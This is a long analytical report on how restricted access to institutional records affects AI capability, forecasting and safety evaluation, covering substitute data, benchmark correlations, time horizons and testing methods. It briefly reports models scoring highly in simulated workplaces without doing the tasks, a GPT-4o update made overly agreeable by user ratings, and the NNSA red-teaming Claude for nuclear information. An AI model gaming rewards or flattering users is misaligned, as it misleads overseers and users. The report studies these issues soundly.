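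Invented tasks can also differ from real ones. *State of Data* (Cai, 2026) alleges that suppliers routinely sell examples that experts produced on request as if they were records of real work. Cai, who works in the data trade, also describes a circular business in which a supplier has experts solve plausible tasks, keeps those on which a model disagrees with them, publishes these as a difficult benchmark, and then sells data for improving on it. The benchmark may be hard mainly because of how the supplier chose the tasks.

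### Simulated workplaces

A model can't easily practise on a real company, because a customer who gets a bad email will remember it. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, argues that practice requires a setting where the model can start again, make many attempts efficiently, and get a reward for good ones (quoted in Willison, 2025). Suppliers therefore build copies of workplace software and fill them with realistic data. In one of Barber and Denain's examples, a model uses a copy of a Bloomberg terminal to work out several companies' growth over five years, and a program checks the figures. Another product, Roots, imitates a whole holding company, where agents practise financial services and manage complicated calendars (beSpacific's *AI's New Training Data*).

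A copy of a website costs around $20,000, and a faithful copy of a product as complex as Slack, the workplace chat program, costs about $300,000. Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as shared ones. To teach a model insurance administration, a developer might buy 5,000 tasks at $1,000 each and ten software copies at $300,000 each. This would cost $8 million with shared rights, or $32 million to $40 million with exclusive rights. Mechanize estimates that computing would add $12 million.

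A leading developer could afford this for many fields. Barber and Denain cite a 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on such environments over a year, while OpenAI's projected spending on computing for research in 2026 was about $19 billion. Their interviewees worried more about quality. One complained that many suppliers produce website copies that are too buggy to use for training. Others said that models find ways to score highly without doing the task, and that closing these loopholes takes many rounds of testing.

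Models have become much better at operating software since this market began. On OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks, Claude's score rose from about 15% in October 2024 to 61% in September 2025. Developers don't disclose how much of such gains came from training in simulated workplaces. A copy of Slack doesn't include the company that uses it, and simulated colleagues behave only as their designer expected real ones to.

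### Synthetic data

Developers can also generate examples by computer, as Dau and colleagues did when they translated Java into COBOL. The main costs are computing and quality checks. In *Something changed in how AI gets fed*, Lorica (2026) describes a system that turned about 1,900 hours of first-person video of people into more than 18,000 hours of training data for robots. Software maps the person's movements onto a robot's body, inserts robot arms into the video and filters the results. The developers then combine the output with recordings of real robots. Hardly anyone had recorded robots doing the work, so no institution was withholding this data.

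A company can also start collecting data where no records exist. *Training AI Where Data Doesn't Exist*, by shirlawncap, gives the example of Buildots, which tracks construction work with 360-degree images from hard hat cameras. This takes longer than generating synthetic data and still requires each site owner's permission.

Generated data can include many variations of the cases in its source but adds little about cases the source lacks. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues found that when each version of a model trains on the previous version's output, rare cases disappear first. Other researchers have found that keeping the original data in the training set largely prevents this, but a developer cannot do that if the hospital that holds the data has refused to share it.

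### Records bought from failed companies

Companies that are closing have less reason to guard their records than the banks and chipmakers that refuse to share theirs. SimpleClosure, which helps start-ups shut down, has handled nearly 100 sales of company data in a year. TechSpot reports prices of $10,000 to $100,000 each. Futurism's *Whale Fall* reports that founders recovered over $1 million in total, so most deals were probably near the bottom of that range. Gizmodo's *Failed Companies Are Selling Old Slack Chats and Email Archives* mentions some sellers receiving hundreds of thousands of dollars. One company, cielo24, sold 13 years of Slack messages, emails and project tickets.

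These archives contain real working steps, including disagreements and abandoned plans, which invented tasks tend to lack. They are also biased, because they come only from companies that closed. Futurism asks whether the habits of failed companies are the best preparation for running a business. A model can't learn from these records alone which decisions separate firms that survive from firms that don't.

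The sellers are also mostly start-ups, whose messages contain little about how a bank refuses a loan or a refinery handles a fault. Closed hospitals won't fill this gap, because American privacy law still protects their patients' charts. Cai adds that a closed company's archive doesn't grow, while a working business keeps producing new decisions as models improve and old examples become too easy.

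### Engineers inside client firms

AI companies now also send their own staff, usually called forward deployed engineers, to work inside other firms. OpenAI set up a subsidiary for this in May 2026 with $4 billion from investors. The subsidiary had hundreds of engineers after buying two consultancies, the second of which was Northslope in July (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI buys Northslope to sell AI adoption, not models*). Anthropic's equivalent is Ode, a $1.5 billion venture with Blackstone and other investors that had about 160 engineers in August (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). Amazon's cloud division, AWS, committed $1 billion to a similar unit (Constantin, 2026, *AWS puts $1bn into forward-deployed AI engineers*).

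The best measured result comes from BBVA, a Spanish bank whose staff had spent months building a tool for analysing credit risk. 赵 reports in *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司”*, a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report, that an OpenAI engineer helped raise the tool's accuracy from under 60% to 80%. The new design included agents that review other agents' work. The reported gain thus came from using a model better, and 赵 doesn't mention training one on the bank's loans. BBVA is a founding partner of OpenAI's subsidiary, so it has an interest in the project's success.

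Embedded engineers can learn which tasks matter to a bank, what it counts as an error and where models fail, even if they take no records with them. Their employer could then pay contractors to write similar tasks. Foody makes the same point about Mercor, which works for both AI developers and other firms: "What we learn on one side makes us better on the other." How much an engineer may reuse depends on the contract. The method is slow, since a typical team has one to five engineers and an engagement lasts months or years.

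### Learning from use

Users also produce training data when they accept, correct or ignore a model's work. Cursor, a code editor, trains its suggestion model on whether programmers accept the suggestions. In September 2025 it reported that a new version of the model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. This data costs little to collect, but only a company with many users can get enough of it.

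A user's immediate reaction can be misleading. A programmer may accept a line of code that causes a failure six months later, and people often like answers that flatter them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o too agreeable and later attributed the problem partly to training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

OpenAI and Anthropic don't train on business customers' data without permission, so the usage data they train on comes mainly from consumers. Some experts AISI interviewed thought models would need to keep learning on the job to automate most cognitive work. Even if developers build models that can do this, an employer could let a model learn from its staff but forbid the developer to share what the model learned with anyone else.

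### What the substitutes leave out

Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000. A developer needs about 30,000 patients' records for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Doctors can write such cases from memory, but their examples won't show how often the reaction occurs or reveal early signs that the doctors missed. Simulators likewise can't reveal faults that nobody thought to include.

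Substitutes also can't speed up outcomes that take years to appear. If a model recommends a ten-year loan today, nobody can give that recommendation a final score until the borrower repays or defaults. A bank's old files already show how past loans turned out, so a computer can use them like Wei's answer key and mark a model's predictions immediately. NYU Langone's records allowed the same check on predictions about returning patients.

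The two explanations overlap because a data holder that withholds past outcomes also prevents outsiders from quickly checking a model's work on tasks whose results take a long time to appear. But even a full archive lacks some answers. A bank, for example, never finds out whether most of the applicants it refused would have repaid.

Some decisions leave no usable explanation. A loan officer might turn down an applicant after an uneasy phone call and record only the refusal. Bridgewater's experiment suggests that a model can infer unwritten judgment from enough labelled decisions if it has the same information the expert had. If nobody recorded the call, developers can't get what the officer heard from the bank's archive or from a paid expert.

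### Access and checkability together

Sorting fields by both access and checkability shows where the two explanations disagree:

| | Answers easy to check | Answers hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Open field** | Mathematics: both explanations predict strength | Philosophy: access predicts strength, checkability predicts weakness |
| **Closed field** | COBOL and chip design: access predicts weakness, checkability predicts strength | Business negotiation: both predict weakness |

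GPT-4o writes poor COBOL, even though a computer can test a COBOL program almost as easily as a Python one. This supports the explanation that models are weak where developers lack access to data. Fine-tuning on translated programs greatly improved COBOL performance, which shows that checking and substitute data can close much of the gap without a bank's help. Chip design followed a similar path, with models doing far better on short exercises than on larger ones. Closed records therefore seem to delay AI's progress in work that can be checked, and the delay is longer for realistic tasks.

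METR found that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments despite a vast public literature, which supports the checkability explanation. Fable 5.2's lapses of taste in Mollick's test fit the same pattern. But the verifier's rule does not easily explain translation, which is also hard to mark automatically. Models became good at it early, mostly by learning from public text.

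Records may bring a model to roughly the level of the people who produced them, while checking its output may let it go further. This would explain why models translate well but prove theorems that nobody had proved before. The explanation is a conjecture, and it leaves out how much effort developers put into each field. Lean and COBOL code are both scarce and checkable, but far more AI researchers worked on Lean.

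AI also does well on some work in closed fields where answers are hard to check. In September 2025 OpenAI introduced GDPval, in which experts compare models' work with that of professionals from 44 occupations. The best model matched or beat the professionals on about 48% of tasks at first, and on 71% by December 2025. The tasks came with the files needed to complete them, and most took hours rather than months. For self-contained assignments like these, a capable general model may need few of an institution's past records.

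Too few tests exist to fill in the table with confidence. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* finds that only 208 of 923 American occupations have a task with at least five benchmark prompts. Those 208 include 29 of the 36 computing and mathematics occupations but only 12 of the 89 healthcare practitioner occupations. Mercor sells evaluations, and its count leaves out many older tests because it includes only public agent benchmarks that models haven't yet mastered. Even so, the imbalance makes it hard to tell whether models are weak at closed or hard-to-check work or just haven't been tested on it enough.

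## What this means for forecasting

Forecasters usually extend the trend in public benchmark scores. Most of those benchmarks cover fields with open data and work that a computer can grade, so a forecast for a hospital or a bank tends to overstate how well a general model will do there. It can also leave out specialist models that the data holder has trained for itself.

Using NYU Langone's notes, general models without extra training were much worse than the hospital's own small model, Lang1, at predicting which patients would return to hospital. A forecaster who saw that general models had nearly mastered medical licensing questions by 2024 might have expected them to soon be good at most medical tasks. That forecast would have overestimated general models and underestimated what AI could do inside that hospital.

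*The myth of the monolith* (Kerry and Mishra, 2025) points out that most systems for self-driving cars and medical imaging are specialised models rather than general language models. Epic's Comet, another specialised model, reads coded medical events instead of text, so language benchmarks can't measure its performance.

Extrapolating from a low score in a closed field can be just as misleading. In the Munich study, the best model trailed hospital doctors by 16 points, but a stronger general model later beat two senior doctors on patients from the same hospital.

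### Why benchmark scores move together

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others, which is an argument for ignoring differences between fields. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models in the same order. The correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks of the same kind, such as two coding tests, and still 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds. If this held everywhere, a forecaster could predict one overall score and use it to estimate the others.

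The best-known overall score is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines dozens of benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula behind it:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (C - D)}}$$

*C* is the model's ability (the index itself), *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is how steeply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all three numbers from models' results, so *D* measures difficulty for models, which may have little to do with how hard people find the test. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

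Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering. Models without such training improved by only 6 points a year.

*Principal component analysis* finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first sum accounts for about half the variation and gives every benchmark a positive weight, so it seems to measure general ability. The second sum is barely distinguishable from noise. It is high for models that are good at acting as agents but weak at vision and advanced mathematics, and the five highest scorers were all Claude models.

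Other researchers have found different numbers of underlying abilities. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, one 2023 study found three and another found one, partly because they tested different models. Epoch AI also had to fill in missing scores using those of similar models, which may make the benchmarks look more alike than they are.

Much of the correlation between test scores comes from time. A 2026 model beats a 2023 model at almost everything, so scores on any two tests that include both models will tend to correlate. This doesn't show that progress in one field causes progress in another. Epoch AI describes two possibilities that would produce similar scores. In the "deep" one, a single ability underlies everything, and improving it improves performance on every task. In the "contingent" one, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want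 them all.

The difference between the deep and contingent worlds matters most for closed fields. In the deep world, a model that keeps improving at mathematics and code will also improve at judging loans. In the contingent world, benchmarks rise together because developers obtain suitable training data for each, and a field whose records they can't get may fall behind. Epoch AI takes Claude's uneven results as weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's focus on coding agents didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. That imbalance may be shrinking, as Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) puts the mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 within a point of their general scores.

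Even in open fields, a model's score in one domain only loosely predicts its score in another. Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, compared coding with graduate-level science questions for 34 models and found a correlation of 0.72. Given a model's coding score, the 95% prediction interval for its science score is plus or minus 16 points. The relationship also varied by developer, with Google's models gaining 1.15 points in science for every point in coding and DeepSeek's gaining 0.23, although each estimate rests on only a few models. Developers supplied most of the scores themselves. Coding scores are probably even less reliable for predicting performance in closed fields.

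### Time horizons in different domains

METR offers a way to compare fields that doesn't assume a common ability. A model's 50% *time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated this for nine benchmarks and for Tesla's driving software:

| Domain | Time horizon in early 2025 | Growth |
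|---|---|---|
| Software, contest mathematics, science questions | about 50 to 200 minutes | doubling every 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or a browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Driving (Tesla) | not comparable | doubling about every 20 months |

Horizons differed across fields far more than their growth rates did, except in driving. Computer use was about two years behind software but improved at a similar pace. A fixed handicap would produce this pattern. At one doubling every four months, a field with a horizon 50 times shorter is just under two years behind.

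Institutional control of data does not clearly explain the slower progress in either computer use or driving. One computer-use test's designers attributed 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks. Driving improved most slowly of all, even though Tesla trains its driving software on recordings from its customers' cars and so does not depend on an outside data holder.

The horizons are also less certain than their growth rates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid METR's software analysis with the uncertainty in human completion times included. Doubling times changed by less than 10%, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The same ratio between two horizons can also mean different amounts of progress, since Fithian found that models have about as much trouble with 2-minute tasks as with 30-minute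 ones.

METR has since revised its software measurements twice. In January, METR (2026) used a larger set of tasks and again found a long-run doubling time of 196 days. In November, Kinniment and colleagues added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially but that models remained weaker at judgment than at coding. The new tasks concern AI research, so the November update extends the comparison to work that is hard to check, but not to closed fields.

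### Are closed fields in the data?

Closed fields are almost absent from both datasets. The benchmarks with the largest weights in Epoch AI's general component cover science questions, mathematics, programming, puzzles and games. METR notes that its nine benchmarks leave out most of the skills needed for management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the US. It also expects benchmarks to be easier for models than real work, because they are easy to score and therefore to train on. Researchers may also prefer to build benchmarks where they expect progress soon. Both effects would make a forecast too optimistic for fields without benchmarks.

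An index named after a profession doesn't necessarily solve this. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* covers only software, mathematics and cybersecurity, and it scales all three to rise at the same overall pace, so they can't show which field is progressing faster in the long run. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, publishes indexes for law, medicine and finance. Its *Capability Indexes Methodology* explains that each index weights a set of capabilities by how often they appear in that field's tasks. A model's legal index can therefore rise because the model improved at a skill that legal work shares with other fields.

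The broadest evidence comes from *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), in which people with job experience rated models' answers to more than 6,000 kinds of text-based task from across the US economy. Averaged over 41 models, 60% of answers were usable without edits. The rate was 49.8% for legal work, the lowest of any job family, 55.6% for both finance and computing, and 64.9% for the work of doctors, nurses and other health practitioners.

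This appears to be good evidence that closed fields are not much harder for general models, but the results apply best to ordinary professional writing and analysis, where private records may never have mattered much. Every prompt contained all the information the model needed, so the survey did not test the effect of restricted access at the time of use, and it left out tasks that depend on a long case file. Raters also judged how good an answer looked rather than whether the patient recovered or the borrower repaid. Task length differed between job families too, averaging 3.8 hours for health practitioners and 20.2 for computing.

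### How long a data penalty delays a field

A simple model shows how a lack of data would affect the date at which AI masters a field. Suppose a model has mastered the field when

$$C(t) - P \geq T$$

Suppose missing data adds a fixed penalty of *P* points to the index score a model needs to master a field. If the best general model's score rises by *r* points a year, the penalty delays mastery by *P*/*r* years. With *r* at 14 and *P* at 10, the delay is 0.71 years, or about 8.6 months.

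The calculation rests on these assumptions:

- One number describes general ability well enough, and it rises in a straight line.
- Ability in the field rises point for point with the index, apart from the penalty.
- Mastery has a sharp threshold, and the threshold doesn't depend on access to data.
- Developers put as much effort into the closed field as into an open one, and nobody trains a specialist model.
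- The penalty is 10 points. This is an illustration, since no one has measured it for any profession.

A fixed penalty is probably the least realistic part. Better general models may transfer more skill into the field, which would shrink the penalty. But in the experiments that removed medicine or viral proteins from training data, larger models fell further behind unfiltered ones, so the penalty could also grow. The table takes a field that AI would master in 12 months if its records were open, and starts every closed case with a penalty of 10 points:

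| What happens to the penalty | Month of mastery | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 10 points | 20.6 | 8.6 |
| Halves every year | 15.5 | 3.5 |
| Grows by 1 point for every 5 points of general progress | 25.7 | 13.7 |
| Falls to 2 points in month 12, after a release in month 6 | 13.7 | 1.7 |
| Falls to 2 points in month 18, after a release in month 12 | 18.0 | 6.0 |

The last two rows assume that developers need six months to turn released records into a finished model. In the last row, the field gains 8 points at once, as much as the index normally gains in seven months, and reaches mastery. A forecaster who had extrapolated from the field's own scores would have expected mastery more than two months later. A release in month 18 would change nothing, because general progress would bring the field to mastery before a model trained on the records was finished.

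Transfer may also never remove the whole penalty, as the transfer gap discussed earlier implies. If it can remove at most 6 of the 10 points, and halves what is left of those 6 every year, the delay is 5.3 months instead of 3.5. Whether the penalty shrinks or grows matters even more for a field further from mastery. If AI would need three years to master the field with open data, a penalty that halves every year delays mastery by only one month, while the growing penalty in the table delays it by nearly 20.

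The length of the delay depends as much on the pace of general progress as on the size of the penalty. At the earlier rate of 6 points a year, gaining 10 points took 20 months. Epoch AI analyzed a longer period and found a rate of about 15 points a year after April 2024, which would make the delay 8 months.

Progress may now be much faster. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Doubling the rate of 14 points a year would cut the delay to 4.3 months, and the range gives 2.9 to 6.6 months. Outsiders can't easily check this estimate because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence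 METR found most informative.

A 10-point penalty would also be hard to detect, because it is about as large as the width of the 90% prediction interval for Epoch AI's trend. For early December 2026, the trend gives 168.8 for the next record-setting model, with an interval from 165.2 to 175.0.

### The gap between public and private code, in months

Software has the paired scores needed to estimate a lag. On SWE-Bench Pro, four models that ran with the same agent software scored about 10 points lower on private code than on public code. Rearranging the index formula turns such a gap into index points:

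$$\Delta C = \frac{1}{\alpha}\left(\ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{q}{1-q}\right)$$

Here *p* is the public score and *q* is the private one. The part in brackets averages 0.41 for the four models. The gap also depends on the slope, *α*, which varies a good deal between benchmarks. In Epoch AI's two worked examples, *α* is 0.08 for WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and 0.21 for ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. The gap is 5.1 index points with WeirdML's slope and 2.0 with ARC-AGI's. At 14 points a year, those gaps equal 4.4 months and 1.7 months.

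Another method uses the benchmark's own history instead of a slope. The best public score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. At that rate, the gap equals about 1.3 months of progress. Better agent software may account for some of the rise, so this estimate could be too low.

A reasonable estimate is therefore one to four months. If the same few hard tasks lowered all four models' scores, sampling error widens the range to between half a month and seven months. The true effect of privacy could still be zero, because nobody matched the public and private tasks.

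The lag is also a poor guide to hospitals or banks, because software is an open field. COBOL is a closer comparison. GPT-4o solved about 90% of the short exercises in Python and 16.4% in COBOL, a gap that the same formula converts to a penalty of 18 to 48 index points. At 14 points a year, general models would need 16 to 41 months to do as well in COBOL as GPT-4o did in Python. GPT-4o was released in May 2024, so they would reach that level between September 2025 and October 2027. Leaked answers probably inflated the Python score, so the true lag may be shorter, and a developer could shorten it further by training on translated programs.

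### Three forecasts for three fields

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* is the clearest forecast based mainly on growth in computing power. It expects the computing power used to train the largest models to keep growing four- to fivefold a year, reaching about 1,000 times the 2025 level by 2030. It also predicts, based on existing benchmarks, that AI will by then write complex scientific software from a plain description, help mathematicians turn proof sketches into formal proofs, and answer open-ended questions about biology protocols.

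Epoch AI treats these predictions as a minimum because it extrapolates only where AI has already begun to improve. The study named proving a substantial new theorem without help as a task on which scaling had yet to bring much progress. In November 2026, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge had found with Claude. The forecast was too low in mathematics, a field with open data and checkable answers, where a forecaster who emphasises either data access or checkability would have expected the fastest progress.

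No one seems to have published competing forecasts for closed fields, so the dates below are rough guesses at what each view implies. The compute-led view used here is purer than Epoch AI's, because Epoch AI expects specialist data to be crucial in some fields. The checkability column follows Wei's rule.

| Milestone for a general model | Compute-led view | Checkability-led view | Data-access view |
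|---|---|---|---|
| Writes 80% of realistic chip modules correctly at the first attempt | 2027 | 2027, because a simulator can mark practice attempts | 2028 or later, unless chipmakers license their designs |
| Predicts hospital returns as well as a model trained on that hospital's records | around 2028 | once developers can score predictions against past outcomes | once hospitals license records, with their own models ahead until then |
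| Scores philosophical arguments as well as people do | 2027 | after 2030 | 2027, because the literature is public |

Chip design and philosophy are the useful tests, because the checkability and data-access views lead to different predictions about both. Their predictions about hospitals are nearly the same, since the same records would provide both the training data and the answers to check against. Only the compute-led view predicts that AI will succeed there without any records.

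### Observations that would favour each view

Some of the evidence should arrive on dates that forecasters can write down now:

- By the end of 2027, general models reach the chip design milestone although no large chipmaker has licensed its designs. This would count against the data-access view and fit both of the others.
- In October 2027, the best general models still score well below 90% on the short COBOL exercises. This would favour the data-access view, because the exercises are easy to check and general progress should have closed even the largest gap estimated above.
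- By the end of 2028, models score a fresh set of philosophical arguments as well as people do. This would count against the checkability-led view, unless developers had paid philosophers to write detailed marking guides.
- Within a year of a bank or hospital group licensing a large archive for training, the buyer's models pull ahead in that field of rivals with similar index scores. This would favour the data-access view. If the rivals kept pace without the records, the compute-led view would gain.
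- From March 2029, the European Health Data Space is due to let researchers and companies apply to reuse most kinds of health record. A jump in European medical models over the following two years would favour the data-access view. It might appear first in specialist models, because users will have to work with the data inside secure computer systems.
- In 2030, workers repeat the survey by Mertens and colleagues with real case files. The original projection is that models will complete 88% to 97% of the tasks acceptably by then. Similar results for legal and financial work, without new data deals, would strongly favour the compute-led view.

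The effect of a data deal is hard to isolate, because a company that pays for a bank's records will probably also hire bankers, write loan tasks and build better tools, any of which could improve its models. The best comparison would be with a rival that spent about as much on banking but didn't get the records, with both companies' models tested on the same unseen loan files.

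## Where safety evaluations are needed

A bank that keeps its loan records from AI developers will often keep them from evaluators too. Evaluators test models for errors and dangerous abilities, and they work at AI companies, government institutes, nonprofits and universities. To test how well a model judges loans, they need past applications the model hasn't seen and records of what happened to the borrowers. A developer would want the same kind of data for training. A test needs far fewer records, and the model doesn't have to retain any of them, so the bank takes a smaller risk. But the bank also has less to gain, since evaluators seldom pay for data.

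Public substitutes are scarce. Kim and colleagues at SAP wanted to compare their 557 internal business tasks with public industrial ones, but the two public collections they used held a total of only 16 tasks, too few for testing models. In a closed field, outsiders may therefore be unable to tell how weak or strong a model is.

### General models without tests on real records

OpenAI released Whisper, a general speech-recognition model, in 2022 and advised against using it in high-risk settings. Companies built it into medical tools anyway. In October 2024 the Associated Press reported that more than 30,000 clinicians used a tool from one such company, Nabla, to turn conversations with patients into notes.

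University researchers ran Whisper on 13,140 short recordings from a research archive and found invented phrases or sentences in about 1% of the transcripts. They judged 38% of the inventions harmful, such as those that added violence to what the speaker had said. Many of the speakers had a language disorder and none of the recordings came from a doctor's visit, so the rate in clinics could be quite different. Nabla deleted its recordings for data safety, so nobody could later check a note against what the patient had said.

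Chatbots have a similar gap. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, it cited its own test, HealthBench, which has 5,000 realistic but invented conversations and marking guides written by 262 doctors. But the product reads patients' actual records, which contain duplicates, contradictions and mistakes. Invented tests can miss failures that appear in realistic settings. AISI gives the example of Claude failing to make a profit when Anthropic let it run a vending machine business. But an untested model isn't necessarily a bad one. Penda's clinicians in Nairobi made fewer errors with GPT-4o, and the public knows this only because Penda allowed a study on real visits.

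### Specialist models that outsiders can't test

Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before any independent team published a large test of it. Epic developed the model on about 405,000 patient encounters and told hospitals its AUROC was 76% to 83%, where random guessing scores 50%. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays and measured an AUROC of 63%. At the alert threshold they studied, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis while raising an alert in 18% of all stays. Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before they use it.

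Michigan could run this test because it was an Epic customer and had its own patients' records. Comet, Epic's newer model, could be tested the same way once hospitals use it. A bank or chipmaker that uses a model only internally has no customers who could test it. Its own staff may test the model carefully, but they have an interest in the result.

### Sudden gains from new data

In September 2023, hobbyists found that a new OpenAI model, GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, played chess about as well as a good club player, while ChatGPT often made illegal moves. OpenAI hadn't announced the ability. That December, its researchers disclosed that GPT-4's training data included chess games between players rated 1,800 or higher. Similar data probably explains GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct's skill, although OpenAI hasn't confirmed this.

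Chess games are public, so OpenAI didn't need a deal to get them, and no developer appears to have documented a similar jump after buying a private archive. But in a closed field, gains from new data could go unnoticed. Outsiders found the chess ability because anyone can play against a model. If an AI company bought a bank's loan files, hardly anyone outside the deal could measure the improvement.

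### Nuclear weapons

US law treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment someone produces it. An AI company therefore can't simply hire experts to write test questions and answers, as it would for law or medicine. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that looks after the American arsenal, has the knowledge and clearances.

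In April 2024, NNSA experts began "red teaming" Claude 3 Sonnet in a top secret environment, trying to get dangerous information out of the model. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in such an environment.

After a year of this work, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a secrecy level that let Anthropic's staff see it. Anthropic used the list to build a *classifier*, a program that labels conversations much as a spam filter labels email.

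Checking the classifier was awkward because the NNSA couldn't share its secrets and Anthropic wouldn't share its users' conversations. Anthropic generated artificial prompts from the NNSA's examples, ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked them against the correct labels. They repeated this several times. In the reported test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts, raised no false alarms, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly.

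These percentages imply that about 73% of the prompts were concerning. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the total at more than 300, so perhaps 80 were harmless. Even with no false alarms among 80 harmless prompts, the actual false-alarm rate could be almost 4%. Even a 1% rate would matter. If 100 of every 100,000 nuclear conversations were concerning, the classifier would catch about 95 of them but also flag about 1,000 harmless ones.

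The classifier raised false alarms when Anthropic ran it on part of Claude's real traffic. It flagged conversations about news from the Middle East, and Anthropic had to add a step that reviews several flagged conversations together. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic's red team, whose members didn't know it was running. Anthropic gives no error rates for real traffic.

Anthropic published the method and the scores, and planned to share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Its account leaves out the list of signs and the results of the NNSA's red teaming. The public therefore knows how well the filter sorts artificial prompts, but not whether Claude could help someone build a weapon.

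Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, calls the project "security theater". She argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier is moot. This argument applies the institutional explanation to weapons and has the same weakness, because a model might work out part of a design by combining public facts. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists without access to secrets to design a bomb, and they produced a credible design within three years. Judging whether Claude can do anything comparable requires people who know what a working design looks like, and most of them work for governments.

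Some nuclear questions can be tested without secret information. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) presents a test of how models respond to nuclear-policy scenarios. Scale built it with the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank. The test can show whether a model gives reckless advice in a crisis, but not whether the model knows how to build a warhead.

Relying on one government agency is also risky. Early in 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The dispute had nothing to do with how well the nuclear tests worked. Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, reports that after the order the Department of Energy put all its contracts with Anthropic and uses of its technology under review.

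By June, US intelligence agencies had nevertheless tested Anthropic's Mythos model on classified computer systems. The two public accounts of the result differ. Senator Mark Warner, citing the head of the National Security Agency (NSA), told a hearing that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. An unnamed official said it had found certain weaknesses within hours but had not necessarily been able to exploit them in that time (Finley, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). The difference matters a lot for judging how dangerous the model is, but both the NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

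### Taking the model to the data

Evaluators can sometimes avoid moving records at all. MedPerf, a free system from the industry consortium MLCommons, lets hospitals test medical models on their own computers:

1. A committee of doctors and researchers defines the task and supplies two programs, one that puts records into a standard format and one that scores answers.
2. The model's owner packages the model so that it will run on any hospital's computers.
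3. The hospital downloads all three, prepares its records, runs the model on them and scores the results. Patients' data stays inside.
4. The hospital reviews the scores and decides whether to send them to a central server, where the committee can compare hospitals.

In a 2022 contest on outlining brain tumours in scans, the organisers used MedPerf to test 41 models at 32 institutions on six continents. Scans from that many places vary far more than those in one hospital's archive, so testing on them can reveal that a model works in Boston but fails elsewhere.

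The evaluator still has to take a lot on trust. Hospital staff might choose unusually clean records, or label them badly. The evaluator sees an average score but can't read the cases where the model failed, which are often the most informative. The hospital also approves what it sends, so it can hold back an embarrassing result. If the model's owner once had access to the same hospital's records, the model may have trained on some of the test records.

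Evaluators can reduce these problems without taking any records off site. They can decide in advance which records to use, such as those of every tenth patient who left the hospital in March, and send someone to read a small sample on site. Testing at several hospitals also limits how much one unusual archive can affect the result.

MedPerf is also hard to use with leading general models, because it requires the owner to hand over the model, and no leading AI company is likely to send its most valuable model to 32 hospitals. Hospitals could instead send their records to the model inside a protected cloud system, like the one Stanford used to prepare its cancer cases, but they would then have to trust the cloud provider.

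A *secure enclave*, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator can't read, might let an evaluator test a model without either side showing its material to the other. In 2024 the nonprofit OpenMined tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, running a model on test questions inside an enclave. They used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and public biology questions as stand-ins, so the trial showed that the method works but not that it is practical for a model thousands of times larger. The same approach could suit secret nuclear questions. An enclave can prove which program ran on which files, but not that the files were a fair sample of, for example, a hospital's patients.

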